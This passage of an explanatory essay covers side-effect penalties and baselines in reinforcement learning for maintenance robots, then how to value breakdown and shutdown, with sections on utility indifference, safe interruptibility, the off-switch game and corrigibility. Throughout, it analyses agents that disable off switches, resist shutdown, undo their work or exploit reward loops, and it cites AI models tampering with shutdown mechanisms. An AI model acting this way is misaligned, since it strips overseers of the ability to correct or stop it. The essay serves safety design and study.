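A robot that earns a reward of 1 for each time step the floor is clean has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its way, because the reward depends only on the floor. Breaking the vase would be a side effect, a change to the world that the task does not require. Side effects are still common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 frontier language models 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the requested goal.

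The designer could add a penalty for each kind of damage, but nobody can list everything a robot might break over years of work. A side-effect penalty is more general. It charges the agent for the difference between the actual world and a reference state, called the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward for a step as

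task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

where d measures the difference and β sets how much it counts. With a suitable β, the agent walks round the vase, since the detour loses only a little time. It still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because it cannot earn the reward for the omelette in any other way.

### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. A penalty measured against it also counts changes the agent did not cause, so the agent has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In their simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, and the agent's task is only to reach a certain square. With this baseline, two of the three measures of difference they tried led the agent to take the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

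The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalised for letting the customer eat it.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing on its last step. The baseline already includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions, so the agent is penalised only once for each change.

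The choice matters a great deal for the cleaning robot. Suppose its floor starts clean, and d is 1 when the actual floor differs from the baseline floor and 0 when it doesn't. The long-run penalties per step are:

| Baseline | Honest robot | Robot that never cleans |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | β/11 | β |
| Inaction since the start | 10β/11 | 0 |
| Inaction for the last step | β/11 | 0 |

If the baseline is inaction since the start, the baseline floor soon becomes permanently dirty, so the robot receives a penalty for every step its floor is clean. With a reward of 1 per clean step, the robot does best to stop cleaning if β exceeds 1. The stepwise baseline penalises the robot by β each time it cleans, so cleaning is still worthwhile under average reward as long as β is below 10. The starting-state baseline favours cleaning only because this floor happened to start clean. It would also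 penalise the robot whenever its owners rearranged the furniture.

### Putting the vase back on the belt

In another of the 2018 experiments, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking it off, and each episode lasts 20 steps. If the agent had done nothing since the start, the vase would have broken, so a rescued vase counts as a difference from this inaction baseline. The agent can remove that difference by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

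Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with several measures of difference. Unreachability measures how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability distinguishes these cases by averaging, over all possible states, how much harder each is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline. Attainable utility compares how well the agent could do on a set of other tasks from the actual state and from the baseline. The discounted versions treat a longer route to a state as a partial loss, while the undiscounted ones measure only whether a route exists.

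The team trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 seeds, which are repeated runs with different random numbers. No agent with the starting-state or stepwise baseline put the vase back. With inaction since the start, the result depended on the measure:

| Measure of difference | Did the agent put the vase back? |
|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Yes |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | No |
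| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | Yes |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses and gains | Yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | No |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses and gains | Yes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Some of the time |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses and gains | Yes |

The two exceptions arise because an agent that has rescued the vase can still put it back and let it break. The rescue therefore makes no state unreachable, and the agent incurs no penalty that it could escape by undoing its work. But these measures also fail to penalise damage that the agent could repair, even if the repair would take years.

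Poor tuning doesn't explain the failures. For each combination, the team tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best-performing one. A small β doesn't help because the agent has no more reward to gain after collecting the reward of 50, so even a tiny penalty makes it put the vase back. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, so the penalty created the problem.

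The task reward was also faulty. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, said that in the first version of this environment the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again. She fixed this by placing the vase where the agent could not catch up with it after putting it back, and called the fix a hack. A robot that earns a reward for each cleaning exploits the same kind of loop.

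### The same vase in an endless run

Suppose the run never ends. The penalty is 1 for every step on which the vase is safe, γ is 0.99, and the agent can earn the reward of 50 only once. Keeping the vase safe forever then has a total discounted penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, twice the reward.

| Behaviour | 50 for taking the vase off | 1.5 per step while the vase is off |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase alone | 0 | 0 |
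| Take it off and keep it safe | −50 | 50 |
| Take it off and put it back on the next step | About 49 | About 0.5 |

With the single reward, the agent rescues the vase and then puts it back. If it cannot put the vase back, it does not do the task. This failure does not show up in 20-step episodes, because the total penalty reaches only about 18 by then and does not pass 50 until step 69.

A larger single reward doesn't solve the problem. With a reward of 200, rescuing the vase and keeping it scores higher than doing nothing, but rescuing it and putting it back scores higher still, because the agent receives the 200 either way. Under average reward, a single reward of any size averages to zero, while the penalty remains 1 per step.

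A state-based reward removes the agent's incentive to undo its work. If the agent earns r for every step on which the vase is off the belt, keeping it off is worth r − 1 per step after the side-effect penalty. Any r above 1 makes this positive, and putting the vase back would forfeit it on every later step. For other values of β, r must exceed β × d.

The stepwise baseline also works here, with no change to the task reward. The agent receives a single penalty of 1 and a reward of 50, and then has no further penalty to avoid. In 2018 this seemed to be conclusive evidence in favour of the stepwise baseline.

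### When the agent should undo its own changes

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, withdrew that recommendation because the designer wants the agent to do some offsetting. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase inside the house unless the agent closes the door behind it.

A simple stepwise comparison misses this damage. Just after the agent opens the door, the vase is still standing, and by the time the vase falls, the open door is already part of the baseline. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would happen if the agent did nothing from that point on. The simulation runs from both the actual state and the baseline state, and the penalty depends on how the two futures differ, so the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens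 the door.

But the agent incurs that penalty when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce it. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door may even count as a new change. If the baseline is instead inaction since the start, the reference is a house with a closed door and an intact vase, and the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door.

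The same problem arises when an agent drives a car down a straight road towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. Suppose the car holds its speed when the agent does nothing. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalises the agent for the predicted collision when it first accelerates, and the penalty stands even if the agent later brakes. Once the car is moving, the default outcome is that it hits the pedestrian, so stopping counts as a deviation. If the baseline is instead inaction since the start, the car never sets off and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has a reason to brake.

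Maintenance often requires such temporary changes. For example, a cleaning robot has to move a chair to clean under it. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalised for moving the chair and may be penalised again for returning it, so it leaves the chair out of place. One misplaced chair hardly matters, but a robot that works every day for years would gradually disarrange the whole house.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) attribute part of the problem to the rollouts, which assume that the agent never acts again. An agent considering a jump, for instance, cannot assume it will be able to prepare for landing. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead. The agent would then receive a penalty for the vase when it opens the door only if its policy would leave the door open.

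### Letting the task reward protect the result

An intact vase is the purpose of the rescue, while an open door is only a means of getting to the shop. A side-effect penalty can't distinguish the two cases, so the 2020 paper proposes relying on the task reward as well. The penalty measures side effects against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start, which allows all offsetting. The agent receives the task reward in every state where the task is complete. It closes the door because doing so lowers the penalty without reducing the task reward. It leaves the vase off the belt because putting it back would lose the task reward.

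The paper did not test for offsetting in any of its simulated worlds, so this is an argument rather than an experimental result. The calculation for the endless vase supports it, as long as the reward per step exceeds the penalty.

If the designer cannot write such a reward, Krakovna's fallback is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward for the task. When the agent takes the vase off the belt and receives 50, the new baseline is what would happen if it did nothing more, and in that baseline the vase stays safe. Before that point, the agent can still undo temporary changes such as opening a door. The method also needs a rollout at each restart, or effects the agent has already set in motion would become part of the new baseline and go unpenalised. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna called this approach a bit hacky too, and said she had no good answer to which baseline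 is right.

The fallback of restarting the baseline at each reward works only if rewards are rare. A robot that earns a reward of 1 on every clean step would restart its baseline on nearly every step. It would then effectively be using the stepwise baseline, and the problem of misplaced chairs would return. The designer of a maintenance task therefore has to choose between using a state-based reward and restarting the baseline at each reward.

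Restarting the baseline at fixed intervals works with both kinds of reward. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe a baseline that assumes the agent has done nothing since the start of a limited time window. With a one-day window, the robot has a reason to return the chair by evening but none to reverse what it did last year. They argue that undoing old changes can do serious harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on them. However, the penalty misses effects that appear only after the window closes.

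### How much harm the reward can excuse

Lindner and colleagues object that states after the task is complete can contain other harm. A reward for those states that is high enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be high enough to outweigh the penalty for that harm. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1.5 per step for the rescued vase and a penalty of 1 per step, which leaves a net reward of 0.5. If the vase will crush something else on the only free shelf, the agent will still put it there as long as the additional penalty is below 0.5 per step. With a reward of 5, it will do so for any additional penalty below 4.

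The objection is correct, but it applies only when avoiding the harm would mean giving up reward. If another shelf is just as easy to reach, the agent uses it, because the extra penalty for causing harm would still lower its return. Setting the reward only slightly above the penalty would limit the harm further, but the right level is hard to maintain over an endless run. After five years without upkeep, a house differs from a well-kept one far more than it does after a week, so the penalty for good upkeep can grow until it exceeds the reward.

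Their next objection is that many tasks are never complete and instead give rewards at various times. This is a serious problem for a courier, whose deliveries are separate events, but much less so for maintenance, where the designer has already had to specify the condition to maintain and can reward it directly. They also point out that an agent rewarded for as long as its result lasts has a reason to avoid being switched off, which has to be addressed through the value assigned to shutdown.

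Rewarding the condition doesn't protect all of its consequences. Suppose an agent is rewarded for keeping a house warm, and a family stays in it that would have left if it were cold. The family's presence is still a difference from the baseline, so the agent could reduce its penalty by driving them out. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a map of which events cause which others, to exempt the consequences of reaching the goal from offsetting. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a goal state.

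### When doing nothing is harmful

Doing nothing, the reference for both inaction baselines, is often not a sensible one for continuous control, in which the agent has to keep acting to prevent an accident. A car on a motorway will probably crash if the agent stops steering. Starting the comparison earlier may not help, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving.

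The penalty is too lenient when doing nothing would lead to disaster, because the baseline already includes the damage. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent drives along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if a heating controller stops on a freezing night, the pipes may burst and flood the house, ruining the carpet. With that flood in the baseline, the controller receives no penalty for ruining the carpet in some other way. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, the controller is even penalised for keeping the carpet dry.

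This problem is worst for maintenance agents, because people install them where neglect does harm. Lindner and colleagues give a cleaning robot as an example where inaction is safe, and an idle robot does break nothing. But if the penalty compares the world to one where the robot has done nothing since the start, a clean floor still counts as a side effect.

For Krakovna and colleagues, by contrast, the baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe, because its only purpose is to exclude outcomes that the agent did not cause. This view is consistent, but it requires a maintenance agent's task reward to cover every harm the agent is there to prevent. The heating controller's reward would have to cover frozen pipes and damp walls as well as the temperature.

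The alternative is a baseline policy that experts know to be safe. Lindner and colleagues warn that writing one takes time and is not always possible, and they regard the general problem as unsolved. Finding a baseline is easier for maintenance tasks because they often have an ordinary routine, such as a thermostat at a fixed setting or a weekly cleaning rota. If the penalty counts only losses relative to that routine, the agent is penalised for doing worse than ordinary upkeep but not for doing better.

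With a poor baseline, there may also be no value of β that works. Suppose the baseline is inaction since the start, a clean floor counts as a difference of 1 from it and a broken vase as a difference of 0.01, and going round the vase reduces the robot's reward by 0.02 per step. Only a β above 2 protects the vase, but the robot stops cleaning when β is above about 1. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who starts with a high β and lowers it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

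### Comparing random worlds

An agent can also be penalised for chance differences from the baseline. Suppose the baseline is the honest cleaning policy, run in a simulator with its own random dirt. The real and simulated floors are each dirty on 1/11 of steps, independently of each other, so they differ on 2 × 10/11 × 1/11, or about 17%, of steps. A robot that followed the baseline policy exactly would still be penalised on all of those steps.

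Lindner and colleagues propose comparing probabilities instead of particular outcomes. Each floor is clean with probability 10/11, so the difference is zero. They knew of no penalty that used this idea.

Krakovna and colleagues give an example in which a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase in 10% of cases. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and should not break the vase itself in the others. If the agent always stops the person but breaks the vase in one out of nine of the remaining cases, the vase still breaks 10% of the time. A comparison of probabilities therefore shows no difference, although the agent has done both things it should avoid. Repeating the same chance events in both worlds would reveal the interference and the damage, but this is possible only in a simulator.

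### An agent that ties its own hands

Penalties based on what the agent could do have another flaw, time inconsistency, which means the agent gains by restricting its own later choices. Suppose a robot has to walk eight squares along a corridor, and a button lies three squares south of the midpoint. The penalty for each step is the change in the robot's ability to press the button, compared with standing still. This ability is 0.9ⁿ when the button is n steps away. The button is seven steps away at the start, three at the midpoint and seven again at the end, so the penalties add up to 2 × (0.9³ − 0.9⁷), or about 0.50 before discounting.

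If the robot can first block itself from moving south for 12 steps, the button becomes 15 steps away. The robot receives a penalty of 0.9⁷ − 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.27, and then walks down the corridor without further penalty, because moving no longer changes how soon it could press the button. This cuts its total penalty almost in half by ruling out something it was never going to do. Using inaction since the start as the baseline can create a similar incentive, so changing the baseline is not enough.

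A penalty on features of the world, such as the amount of dirt or the position of the furniture, doesn't have this flaw as long as it doesn't refer to the agent's abilities. Naiff and Goel add that penalties on the agent's ability to do things may fail to restrain a second agent that it builds, while penalties on the state of the world apply no matter which agent caused the change. But the designer then has to decide which features matter, and reachability measures were meant to make that unnecessary. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna accepted that a useful measure of side effects probably needs some information about human preferences.

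### Newer penalties

A penalty can also count only the agent's final effect on the world. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) penalise the agent at each step by γ times its distance from the baseline after the step, minus its distance before the step. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate distances cancel over the episode, so an agent that opens a door and closes it before the episode ends receives no net penalty. In their experiments in small simulated worlds, this penalty prevented side effects while allowing the agent to finish its task.

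However, this method needs a final state, which a maintenance task doesn't have. In an endless run with discounting, the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping does. With γ at 0.99, an agent that breaks a vase and so moves from distance 0 to distance 1 receives an immediate penalty of 0.99. It then receives a reward of 0.01 on every later step, and the discounted sum of these rewards is also 0.99, which cancels the penalty.

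The stepwise baseline is still used despite the door example. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it because it penalises each action only once and does not penalise doing nothing.

*RLVP* (2026) trained agents with penalties for breaking explicit rules that a program can check. When the penalty was the only reward, agents learned to do nothing useful, and their success rate fell to zero on every seed. The paper recommends keeping the outcome reward as the main signal and penalising only actions, not omissions. In a maintenance task, neglect is an omission, so under this rule the state-based reward has to discourage it.

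*Task Success Is Not Enough* likewise compares an agent's changes with what the user authorised, rather than with a world in which the agent did nothing. Side effects were most frequent when the request was ambiguous, but even tasks with unambiguous instructions averaged 8.4%. The cleaning robot might be authorised to remove dirt, move itself, and move a chair if it returns the chair within the hour. Applying this rule doesn't require guessing how the house would have changed over ten years without a robot, but it does require a record of who moved each chair, because the family moves them too.

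## Deciding what breakdown, replacement and shutdown are worth

An agent meant to run forever can still stop. A cleaning robot can fall down the stairs or wear out, and its owner can replace it or switch it off. By the usual convention, a terminal state yields zero reward forever. In a maintenance task, this convention assigns a value of zero to breakdown and shutdown, even if the designer never considered either.

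### How a constant makes the end good or bad

If the run cannot end, adding a constant c to every reward raises every policy's discounted return by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. Large constants can make learning harder, but Wan and colleagues found that shifting all rewards by 100 in either direction did not affect algorithms with reward centering.

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes the discounted return of a run that ends after T steps by c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). This amount depends on T, so a positive c favours longer runs and a negative c favours shorter ones.

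The honest cleaning robot earns about 0.9 per step, so with γ at 0.99, continuing is worth about 90. Ending the run is worth 0, so the robot would give up as much as 90 in reward to prevent it. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, a clean step earns 0 and a dirty step earns −1. This doesn't change the best policy in an endless run, but continuing from a clean floor is now worth about −9. If the robot can end the run by driving down the stairs, that is now its best policy. The heating controller penalised for power use and uncomfortable rooms has the same problem, because its reward is never positive. If tripping a safety cut-out ended its run, it would do best to trip it.

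In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that an idealised agent that knows its environment and receives non-negative rewards avoids any action certain to end its existence immediately, provided some other action has a value above zero. They also proved that if the rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever it can.

The effect also occurs in imitation learning, where an agent learns its reward from an expert's behaviour. According to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents tend to prolong episodes when rewards are always positive and end them early when rewards are always negative. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this bias with a simple task in which the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third, which ends the episode.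 Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards early or late endings does well on one version and badly on the other.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes giving the terminal state its own reward, which the agent keeps receiving forever. A reward of r per step makes that state worth r/(1 − γ) on arrival. Its method learns r from the expert's behaviour, but for a maintenance task the designer can work it out from what happens to the floor.

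If the return keeps counting the floor's condition after the robot breaks down, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the loss from a breakdown. With +1 per clean step, continuing is worth about 91. If the robot breaks down on a clean floor and nobody replaces it, the floor stays clean for ten more steps on average, which is worth about 9, so the loss is about 82. With −1 per dirty step, continuing is worth about −9 and breakdown about −91, so the loss is the same. If a replacement arrives after 20 steps on a dirty floor, the loss is only about 16, plus the price of the new robot.

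### The delivery robot

The value assigned to a breakdown determines how much risk the agent should take. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, so a successful trip earns 90 points. But it passes through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points.

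The direct route earns more per trip, averaging 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points. But an irreplaceable robot on this route makes only 99 successful trips on average before someone destroys it, so its expected total is 99 × 90 = 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on trip 112 and keeps earning.

An agent that discounts future reward may still choose the direct route through the crowd. If the points for each trip arrive at its end and the discount factor γ is 0.999 per step, the direct route is worth about 4,440 points and the safe route about 3,960. The safe route becomes better only when γ is above about 0.9992. Under average reward, the safe route is always better, because it earns 4 points per step while the direct route's long-run average is zero.

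If the owner can replace the robot, the answer depends on the cost of doing so. Suppose each destruction costs K points and a new robot starts at once. The direct route earns more per step if

(89.1 − 0.01K)/10 > 80/20

which means that K must be below 4,910. Comparing the routes per trip would give a limit of only 910, because it ignores the fact that direct trips take half as long. The cost K should include the lost parcel as well as the robot. Each step spent waiting for a replacement lowers the limit by 4, so a wait of 100 steps brings it down to 4,510.

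Whether the risk is worth taking also depends on the robot's remaining life. If the robot will wear out after 1,000 steps anyway, the direct route is better, earning about 5,650 in expectation compared with 4,000 for the safe one. Over 10,000 steps, the safe route is better because it earns 40,000, while the direct one earns about 8,910 in expectation.

### Averages over many runs and over one run

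Baumann and colleagues use the robot to introduce ergodicity. A reward process is ergodic if the average reward over one very long run equals the average over many separate runs at a single moment. Rewards on the direct route are not ergodic, because the average across many robots on their first trip is 89.1, but any one robot's long-run average is zero. The average across robots can still be the right figure for a fleet, since a company that replaces every destroyed robot does earn 89.1 per trip before replacement costs.

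The expected total gives the right answer for the delivery robot, as long as it accounts for the trips a destroyed robot will never make. But it can mislead when rewards multiply. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that starts with 100 and bets on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to its stake and tails removes 40%. If the agent always bets everything, its expected wealth grows by 5% per round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, which average 110.25, but three of the four are losses. A typical run multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% per round.

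The team trained an agent with a standard algorithm to choose how much to bet, then ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. The median final wealth was 0.00025. When the reward was instead the change in the logarithm of wealth, the median was 5,645. The first policy had a higher mean, about 48,000 compared with about 16,000, but this appeared only when the team ran it a million times, because the mean came from a few enormous wins.

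*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* argues that average reward would not solve this problem because it still uses an expected value. This holds for the coin game, where the stakes can grow without limit. Maintenance rewards are usually bounded, such as 1 per clean step, so one lucky run cannot make up for a thousand ruined ones, and the main danger is damage that the agent cannot undo.

### States that cannot be left

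In *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, Yu and Heidt (2026) drop the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. They consider worlds with regions that an agent cannot leave after entering, or cannot re-enter after leaving. For example, a robot that drives down a steep slope may be unable to climb back.

Their basic algorithm divides the world into regions where the agent can move freely, learns the best average reward in each, and decides whether to stay in a region or leave it for a better one. They proved that within a finite time it finds a policy with the best average reward. However, the designer must specify in advance which states can follow which. The algorithm may also need data from several runs, since an agent that has fallen down the slope can no longer collect data at the top.

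Average reward also makes the agent extremely cautious about permanent loss. Even if the crowd destroyed the robot on only one trip in a billion, the direct route's long-run average would still be zero, and an agent with an irreplaceable robot would take the safe route forever. A realistic lifespan or a replacement cost removes this extreme result.

An agent that learns from its own experience has the opposite problem. Martin and colleagues proved that their idealised learner becomes more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a risk, because it can never observe its own destruction. Suppose the delivery robot initially considers it equally likely that the crowd is harmless and that it destroys 1% of robots per trip. After 300 safe trips, the robot gives the dangerous case a probability of only about 5%. But if the crowd is dangerous, about 5% of robots survive that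 long, and all of them wrongly conclude that it is probably harmless. The owner can correct this by training on records from the whole fleet, including the robots that did not come back.

### Why a steady reward is a reason to stay on

Shutdown has the same effect on the return as breakdown if both stop the agent's rewards. An agent that receives a single reward of 50 for rescuing a vase loses nothing if it is shut down afterwards. Shutdown always reduces the return of a robot that earns a reward on every clean step, which is one reason Lindner and colleagues object to such rewards. With γ at 0.99, the cleaning robot would accept a loss of up to 90 to prevent shutdown. Under average reward, it would accept any one-off loss, because shutdown would reduce its reward by 0.91 on every later step.

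Some of this incentive disappears if the return also counts the floor's condition after shutdown. The robot then loses no return if an equally good robot replaces it. But it still has a reason to resist shutdown if the owner wants to stop the cleaning altogether, or has noticed that the camera is covered and the reward is wrong.

Side-effect penalties can discourage resistance, depending on what they count. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a small simulated world in which the agent will be shut down before it reaches its goal unless it disables an off switch within two steps. The best behaviour is to leave the switch alone and fail the task. Krakovna and colleagues also tested their side-effect penalties in this world, with these results:

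| Measure of difference | Disabled the switch, starting-state baseline? | Disabled the switch, baseline of inaction since the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | No | No |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, losses only | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, losses and gains | No | No |

If the agent does nothing, it is shut down and can do nothing further. Disabling the switch increases what it can do, so a penalty that counts only losses does not apply. Penalising gains as well fixes this but can also discourage useful changes. The result also depends on how the simulation represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues report that it did not hold in another simulated world, where an interrupted agent got stuck instead of reaching the end of the episode.

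The stepwise baseline needs a further correction. Suppose the penalty measures the change in the agent's ability to stay on, with γ at 0.996. That ability is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it does nothing for one step, because it could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1. Turner and colleagues found in experiments that an agent using this one-step comparison disabled the switch. They recommend inaction rollouts, which compare an agent that stays on with one that has been shut down.

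### Paying the agent to accept shutdown

Another approach, called utility indifference, compensates an agent that is shut down by giving it the reward it would have expected if it had continued. For the cleaning robot, this reward is 90.99 on a clean floor and 90.08 on a dirty one.

The reward for shutdown has to be exact. If it were 80, the robot would still give up a reward of about 10 to prevent shutdown, and if it were 100, the robot would do best to press its own off switch. Even giving the robot the average reward, 10/11, on every step after shutdown is slightly wrong. Those rewards are together worth 90.91, so on a dirty floor the robot would gain 0.83 by switching itself off instead of cleaning.

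A shutdown reward that exactly offsets what the agent loses by stopping leaves it indifferent to shutdown, which is a weak form of safety. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that any small benefit, such as a use for the shutdown button's parts, can then lead the agent to disable the button. If the robot could save 0.01 by unplugging the receiver for its off switch, it would do so.

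*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) studies how to make a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence that event. In one example, a robot is supposed to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert, and later sells drinks to people who wear them. Because it is rewarded for those sales, it gives everyone a wristband. One fix is to reward a sale based on whether the customer would have received a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot cannot change that by handing out more wristbands.

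But shutdown has to depend on what the owner actually does, and Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that this fix does not give people real control. To provide that control, they base the reward on related events that the agent cannot influence, such as the result of a random ID check by a person. They also show how to make an agent act as if an event will never happen, by keeping its reward constant whenever the event occurs. A robot that ignores the possibility of shutdown has no reason to prevent it, but also no reason to prepare for it, so it might leave a bucket on the stairs, planning to collect it later.

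### Interruptions during learning

Repeated interruptions can also bias what an agent learns. If the owner often overrides the robot in the kitchen and makes it drive out, the robot gets little cleaning done there. A method that learns from the actions the robot actually takes may therefore learn to avoid the kitchen. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes Orseau and Armstrong's criterion for avoiding this. A learner is safely interruptible if, in the long run, the policy it learns is optimal for a world without interruptions.

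Q-learning meets the criterion if it explores enough. Its update uses the highest Q-value in the new state, whatever the robot does next, so the owner's override doesn't lower the value of entering the kitchen. However, the proof requires the robot to sometimes ignore the interruption, and the probability that it obeys rises to 1 only in the limit. This is a poor property for an emergency stop, because a robot is most likely to need stopping before it is trained, when it is also least likely to obey.

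The criterion also applies only when the run continues after an interruption. If shutdown ends the run and the robot can learn which states lead to it, Q-learning will correctly learn that those states are worth less.

### An agent that is unsure of its objective

The remedies described so far change the reward or the learning rule. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead assumes that the robot is trying to maximise a person's utility but does not know exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

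Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot instead proposes the action and lets the person decide, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, provided the person knows which case is true and stops the action in the bad one. The team proved that deferring to a rational person in this way is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad.

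But if the person chooses wrongly with probability e, the value of deferring falls to 6 − 10e, so the robot should defer only if e is below 0.4. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, e would have to be below 0.05. In this example, the robot defers only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. After years of work, the robot may be so confident that it has almost no incentive to defer.

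*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that uncertainty is necessary for deference when people are imperfectly rational. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the robot must already be trying to maximise a person's utility, and that building such a robot is a difficult open problem. This is a serious limitation for the designer of a maintenance task, because a robot that treats a reward of 1 per clean step as its whole objective has no uncertainty for the owner's decision to resolve.

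### Avoiding breakdown but accepting shutdown

A maintenance robot should avoid falling down the stairs but let its owner switch it off, even though either event may leave it motionless on a dirty floor. A reward that depends only on whether the robot is running cannot produce both behaviours.

One proposal removes the agent's preference between runs of different lengths, so that it has no reason to prolong its run. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses agents that Cullen and colleagues trained this way in small simulated worlds. The agents learned to choose among the available run lengths almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices performance, because an agent can often do more good in a longer run. In one example, pressing a button extends the run from two steps to five and makes another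 coin available. An ordinary agent presses it, but an agent trained this way presses it only some of the time, however many coins the extension offers.

This objection is especially strong for maintenance. The delivery robot earns more per step on the direct route while it survives, so an agent that compares only runs of equal length may have no reason to avoid the crowd.

*The Off-Switch Game* distinguishes a person switching off a robot from a lightning strike doing so, because only the person's decision is evidence that the robot should stop. A designer can make a similar distinction by recording in the state why the robot stopped, and by penalising breakdown and rewarding shutdown by an authorised person. The shutdown reward must then fall when the value of continuing falls. Suppose a failing motor reduces that value from 90 to 45. With a fixed reward of 90, the robot would gain 45 by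 getting its owner to switch it off. Lowering the reward to 45 removes this incentive.

Accepting shutdown also requires some self-preservation, since a robot with a broken receiver cannot obey a stop signal. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulated a process that would disable a part the agent needed for a successful shutdown. An agent designed only to accept being stopped would not take a small loss to protect the part, but one with an extra term in its utility function for keeping such parts working did.

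No general formula for valuing breakdown, replacement and shutdown is likely to cover every case. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single discounted reward can satisfy five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class. The class includes environments where the agent can modify its reward to exceed twice the normal maximum. A floor-cleaning robot without that ability may be much easier to control.

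Some evidence also comes from more capable systems. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites a finding that some AI models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, though Thorstad notes that clearer instructions removed the resistance in one follow-up test.

For a simple robot, the most reliable precaution is to put the off switch where the robot's actions can't affect it, such as in the building's power supply. The robot may still lose 90 when the owner uses the switch, but it can't prevent that loss. This protection weakens if the robot can lock doors, hide or influence its owner, because it could then indirectly affect whether the switch is used.

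## Training when there are no episodes

A reward that ranks every policy correctly can still produce a bad agent, because the learning algorithm has to learn that ranking from the states the agent visits. Suppose the cleaning robot wedges itself under a sofa early in training. In an episodic task, the next reset frees it. Without resets, all its later experience comes from under the sofa, and it learns nothing about cleaning. Even an agent with varied experience can fail if the errors in its value estimates are larger than the differences in value between good and bad actions.

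### What resets do for a learner

Wan and colleagues tested five widely used algorithms on 21 continuing tasks. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. DDPG, TD3 and SAC can handle continuous actions, such as the force at a robot's joint, and like DQN they learn from stored records of earlier steps. PPO learns only from steps it has just taken with its current policy. Six of the tasks are Atari video games, which reset when the player runs out of lives. The other fifteen involve moving a simulated body, and they differ in how resets happen:

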